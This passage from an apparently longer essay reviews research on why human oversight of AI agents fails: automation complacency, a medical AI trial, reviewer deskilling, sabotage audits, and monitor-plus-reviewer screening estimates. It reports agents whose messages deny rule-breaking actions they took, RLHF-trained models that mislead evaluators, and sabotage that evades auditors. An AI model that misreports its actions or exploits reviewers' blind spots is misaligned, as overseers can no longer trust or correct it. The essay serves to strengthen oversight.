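In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who studied process control, described what she called ironies of automation. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise her argument, the more an automated system can do, the less its operator practises, so the operator is least ready to step in when it matters most.

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed experiments and found that people monitor automation poorly mainly when other tasks compete for their attention, as they do for most users of coding agents. Both experts and novices had this problem, and simple practice didn't fix it. Training and instructions also didn't prevent people from following a decision aid that was wrong.

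In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 participants, more than a third of them final-year medical students and the rest physicians, to classify 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system. They told participants that the system had been 96% accurate in testing. But its advice was right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten, and none of the last ten, in which the picture of the heartbeat didn't even match the sound.

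The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, the AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so all the physicians' wrong answers, about 42% of the total, matched its advice. The physicians would have made some of these mistakes anyway. But half of them also answered before seeing the advice, and the accuracy of those answers didn't decline significantly across the four blocks, so tiredness isn't a good explanation for the fall.

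Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed.

The physicians' confidence in their own diagnoses started to fall before their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that people who disagreed with the system doubted themselves before they doubted it. Sinan Can Demir, the student who spotted the malicious pull request, similarly wavered when the agent argued with him.

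Reviewers can also lower accuracy when the AI is working well, if their disagreements with it are random. In the first block, the AI was right 90% of the time, and the physicians with its help were right 81% of the time.

The auditors of Redwood's earlier benchmark were too suspicious rather than too trusting, and telling reviewers like them to be more sceptical would just produce more false alarms.

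### Wearing down the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's argument in their position paper. They claim that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that agents erode the abilities people need to supervise them.

In their account, users have to get their own task done while also judging each request, following a plan that keeps changing and foreseeing side effects. Most people cope by taking shortcuts, such as trusting the agent to follow its plan or assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. They also do less of the underlying work themselves, so experienced people lose practice and newcomers may never learn enough to recognise a mistake.

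The shortcuts are well documented, but the long-term loss of skill is less certain for agents. Much of the evidence for it comes from other uses of AI, including a study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a chatbot. None of the experiments in the table lasted long enough to test it.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan that is already under way. The distinction is fair, but it shows only that adapting will be harder. People presumably learn something when an agent deletes the wrong files.

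They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers train and evaluate agents partly on whether users approve of the results. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour agents that write confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make careful review even less likely. This happens whenever approval is used as a measure of correctness, even if nobody intends it.

### Persuasive accounts

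*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) found part of that loop in an experiment. It compared models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers people rate highly. Evaluators had three to ten minutes to judge each answer. After training, the models were no better at the tasks, but evaluators accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points for questions about long texts and 18 points for programming.

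Those models are now old, and they wrote answers instead of acting as agents. But the result still shows that ordinary training for approval can make mistakes harder to see, even when nobody asks for that.

An agent's account can also contradict its actions. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested agents as bank employees who had to follow conduct rules while dealing with customers. In 26.1% of the 287 episodes where an agent broke a rule, two AI judges agreed that its message denied the action it had just taken. Typically, the agent processed a withdrawal after the deadline, the customer then asked for an exception, and the agent replied that the deadline had passed.

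Someone who read only the messages would see an agent politely enforcing the rule. The more lenient of the two judges labelled 41.3% of the episodes as containing such denials, so the exact rate depends on the judge. The analysis was exploratory and doesn't establish why the agents wrote what they did.

Persuasion doesn't explain why testers stopped only 13.6% of the commands, because the experimenters had changed only the text of the command. It probably matters more in longer reviews. In the web study, people who accepted wrong answers were more confident when they used the new interface, possibly because of its green check marks. In Shenoy's study, each sabotaged project came with a final report by the researcher who had sabotaged it.

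### What an attentive reviewer still lacks

These four causes don't explain the audits very well. The auditors expected sabotage, had varied work to do, were suspicious enough, and could test what they read, but they still couldn't tell whether the work had been sabotaged. A better explanation is that many flaws are visible only to someone who knows what the work should look like and happens to check the right thing.

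*The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh from the research institute Data & Society, describes this in a computational biology lab where scientists test coding agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the group, but it used a single fly to represent all of them.

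By luck, that fly moved at close to the average speed, so the numbers fell within the accepted range. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". Checking only the output would have missed the problem, which the team caught when they went through the steps.

In the same lab, a quick look does catch some errors. In another task, an agent labels when a fly's leg is on the ground or in the air. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so the researcher plots the positions of both. If one line doesn't rise as the other falls, something has already gone wrong, and a person who knows about flies can see this in seconds.

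But the plot won't reveal a shift of one video frame. The programming language Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB numbers them from one, so an agent that carelessly moves data between them can attach every label to the wrong frame. The lines in the plot will still alternate as they should. A quick check covers the errors it was built for, but a reviewer who sees it pass may assume that it rules out other errors too.

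Reading the whole log isn't a realistic alternative. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents had to find which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The answer fits in one sentence, but the agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log ran to 7,230 words. At 240 words a minute, reading it would take half an hour, so a person with five minutes would get through about a sixth.

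Passi and Singh conclude that overseers need four things: knowledge of what the system can and can't do, a sufficient view of what it is doing, real control over it, and the chance to intervene in time. They argue that developers mostly supply the last, because an approval button is easier to add than a usable account of the work. The testers in Anthropic's experiment had little more than a button. Duke Health's *Comment* on a separate medical commentary has a similar list but explicitly includes time and authority.

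The fieldwork covers one lab whose staff examine agents for a living, so it can't show how common such errors are. But it does explain why general advice to "look more carefully" helps so little.

### Fewer, weightier decisions

If repeated approval requests make people less attentive, the obvious remedy is to ask less often. Mitchell and colleagues recommend asking for approval only when a decision needs human judgement, and letting the agent finish a logical unit of work before a person reviews it all at once.

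Automatic screening makes this feasible. Anthropic reports that about 10% of coding sessions at the payroll company Gusto since mid-May 2026 have included an action that auto mode refused. If people were shown only those refusals, they would have nothing to review in most sessions.

It's much less clear that people decide better when they have fewer decisions to make. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than permission prompts, but the two differ in so many ways that how often users see each one may have little to do with it. Yan's study of plain-language prompts is closer to a direct test. When a model screened the actions and sent only the doubtful ones to a person, people approved 46% of the overreach, compared with about 40% when they judged every action themselves.

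Perhaps people assumed the screening meant someone had already checked. Either way, fewer prompts are worthwhile because they save time, but what each prompt contains probably matters more than how many there are. For example, if a prompt names the files a command will delete, the user may recognise them.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest having reviewers record their own view before they see the AI's recommendation, so that they notice when they disagree instead of going along with the AI.

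Schlicker and colleagues tested whether it helps physicians to classify heart sounds before seeing an AI's advice. Half of the physicians judged each sound first and could change their answer after seeing the advice, while the other half saw the advice first. The two groups did not differ overall. The researchers had predicted that judging first would help when the advice was wrong, but in the last block, where it was always wrong, the physicians who judged first got 52% of their final answers right, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first.

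These physicians sometimes reached the better answer but gave it up when a system with a reported accuracy of 96% disagreed.

One trial with 24 people per group isn't conclusive, and its design was unusual. The system always got worse in the same order and collapsed within 40 recordings, whereas a real fault might develop more slowly or come and go. Judging first may also preserve diagnostic skills over the years, which a single session can't measure.

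The method is also hard to apply to agents. A physician can listen to a heart in a minute, but a user who worked out the right code before looking at the agent's version would already have done the agent's job. It takes less work to write down in advance what a correct result must satisfy. The developers who found silent defects by testing for a specific risk did roughly that.

### Evidence from outside the agent's account

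Demir held on to his correct conclusion because he ran the code. In the banking test, a list of executed transactions would have shown the withdrawals that the agents denied. Software can often collect such evidence even if no one suspects anything.

Reviewers can miss flaws even when they have access to the evidence. Shenoy and colleagues let auditors rerun any experiment with unlimited computing power, and they still missed 74% of the flaws they could have found. The AI auditors, who couldn't run anything, appear to have done better by reading. The hard part of auditing a whole research project is deciding which of many possible tests would settle the question.

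Reviewers also can't reliably find sabotage by looking for surprising results, because honest results often surprise experts too. Researchers at Redwood predicted the results of six of the experiments in advance, and only about 40% of their predictions were fully correct.

Independent evidence therefore works best for narrow questions that someone has chosen in advance, such as whether the reservation exists, which files changed, or whether the test machine can reach the internet.

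### Second reviewers and planted errors

Different auditors find different flaws. Shenoy and colleagues scored each audit on how many flaws it identified, with half credit for a partial diagnosis. A single human audit averaged 22%. Taking the better result from two audits raised this to 34%, and combining all three to six audits of each project raised it to 47%. Two audits by Fable 5.1 together scored 45%, up from 37% for one.

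These combined scores are optimistic because achieving them in practice would require someone to pick the right diagnosis out of many wrong ones, and auditors often gave the right one a low probability. Even with every human and AI audit combined, 13 of the 33 flaws had no full diagnosis.

An organisation can test its reviewers by planting known errors in the agent's output and counting how many they catch. Mitchell and colleagues propose that a reviewer who misses one should get a break, a different task or more training. They admit that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the results.

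Planted errors may improve detection as well as measure it. In the later visual-search experiments by Wolfe's group, short practice sessions with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep a sensible threshold for reporting a target when targets became rare again. Airports already do something like this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. None of the studies covered here tested this on people who review agents.

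In *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, the research organisation GovAI asks AI companies to publish what share of artificial attack transcripts their monitors send to human review, and what share of those the reviewers then escalate. OpenAI has reported that its monitor flags everything its employees flagged independently, but GovAI points out that this means little if employees notice only obvious cases.

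### Screening 10,000 runs

The most promising arrangement is for a monitor to read everything and a person to read what it flags, as in the successful audit of five Claude models. Judging this arrangement requires both of GovAI's figures. An invented example shows how much the monitor's step contributes.

Suppose that 10 of 10,000 runs are harmful, and that the monitor flags 90% of the harmful runs and 1% of the harmless ones. It sends 9 harmful runs and about 100 harmless ones to a person, who needs about 18 hours to read them at ten minutes each. If that person recognises 54% of the 9 harmful runs, a figure taken from the web study, they catch about 5.

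Without the monitor, the same reviewer could spend the same 18 hours on 109 randomly chosen runs. Those would include 0.109 harmful runs on average, and the reviewer would catch about 0.06 of a run. The reviewer would have to repeat this about 17 times to expect one catch.

Screening also eases the problem of rare targets. One run in 1,000 is harmful before the monitor screens the runs, and about one in 12 afterwards, so the reader has a reason to stay alert.

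| Version of the example | Runs to read | Reading time | Harmful runs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 109 | 18 hours | 4.9 |
| Monitor's false alarm rate is 5% | 509 | 85 hours | 4.9 |
| Monitor's hit rate is 22% | 102 | 17 hours | 1.2 |
| Two people read every flagged run independently | 109 | 36 hours | 7.1 |
| No monitor, runs picked at random | 109 | 18 hours | 0.06 |

The row with a 22% hit rate shows that monitors can fail badly on problems they weren't set up to find. *Catching One in Five* (2026) compared an AI judge in a working transaction system with exhaustive human review. In one batch, the judge caught only 2 of the 9 recurring problems that people confirmed. With only nine problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 55%. Some defects showed up only over the course of a conversation, and a judge that scores one turn at a time tends to miss those.

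The table's row for two readers is based on the assumption that they miss different things. If both find the same runs hard, the second reader helps less than the table shows.

The 54% is the least certain number in the example. A monitor's explanation of why it flagged a trajectory should help by pointing the reader to the right place. But it could also mislead the reader, or the reader could ignore it, as most of the warned developers did in *Coding With "Enemy"*.

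In the example, the monitor misses one harmful run and the person dismisses four that it had correctly flagged. If the company acted on every flag, it would deal with all nine harmful runs the monitor caught, but it would also intervene by mistake about 100 times. If a person with an 8% false alarm rate reviewed the flags first, the company would deal with five harmful runs and make about eight mistakes. When an intervention only delays a code change, 100 mistakes in 10,000 runs may be acceptable. They probably aren't when it means an accusation of sabotage against a colleague's project, and in that case the person's main contribution is to clear the innocent runs.
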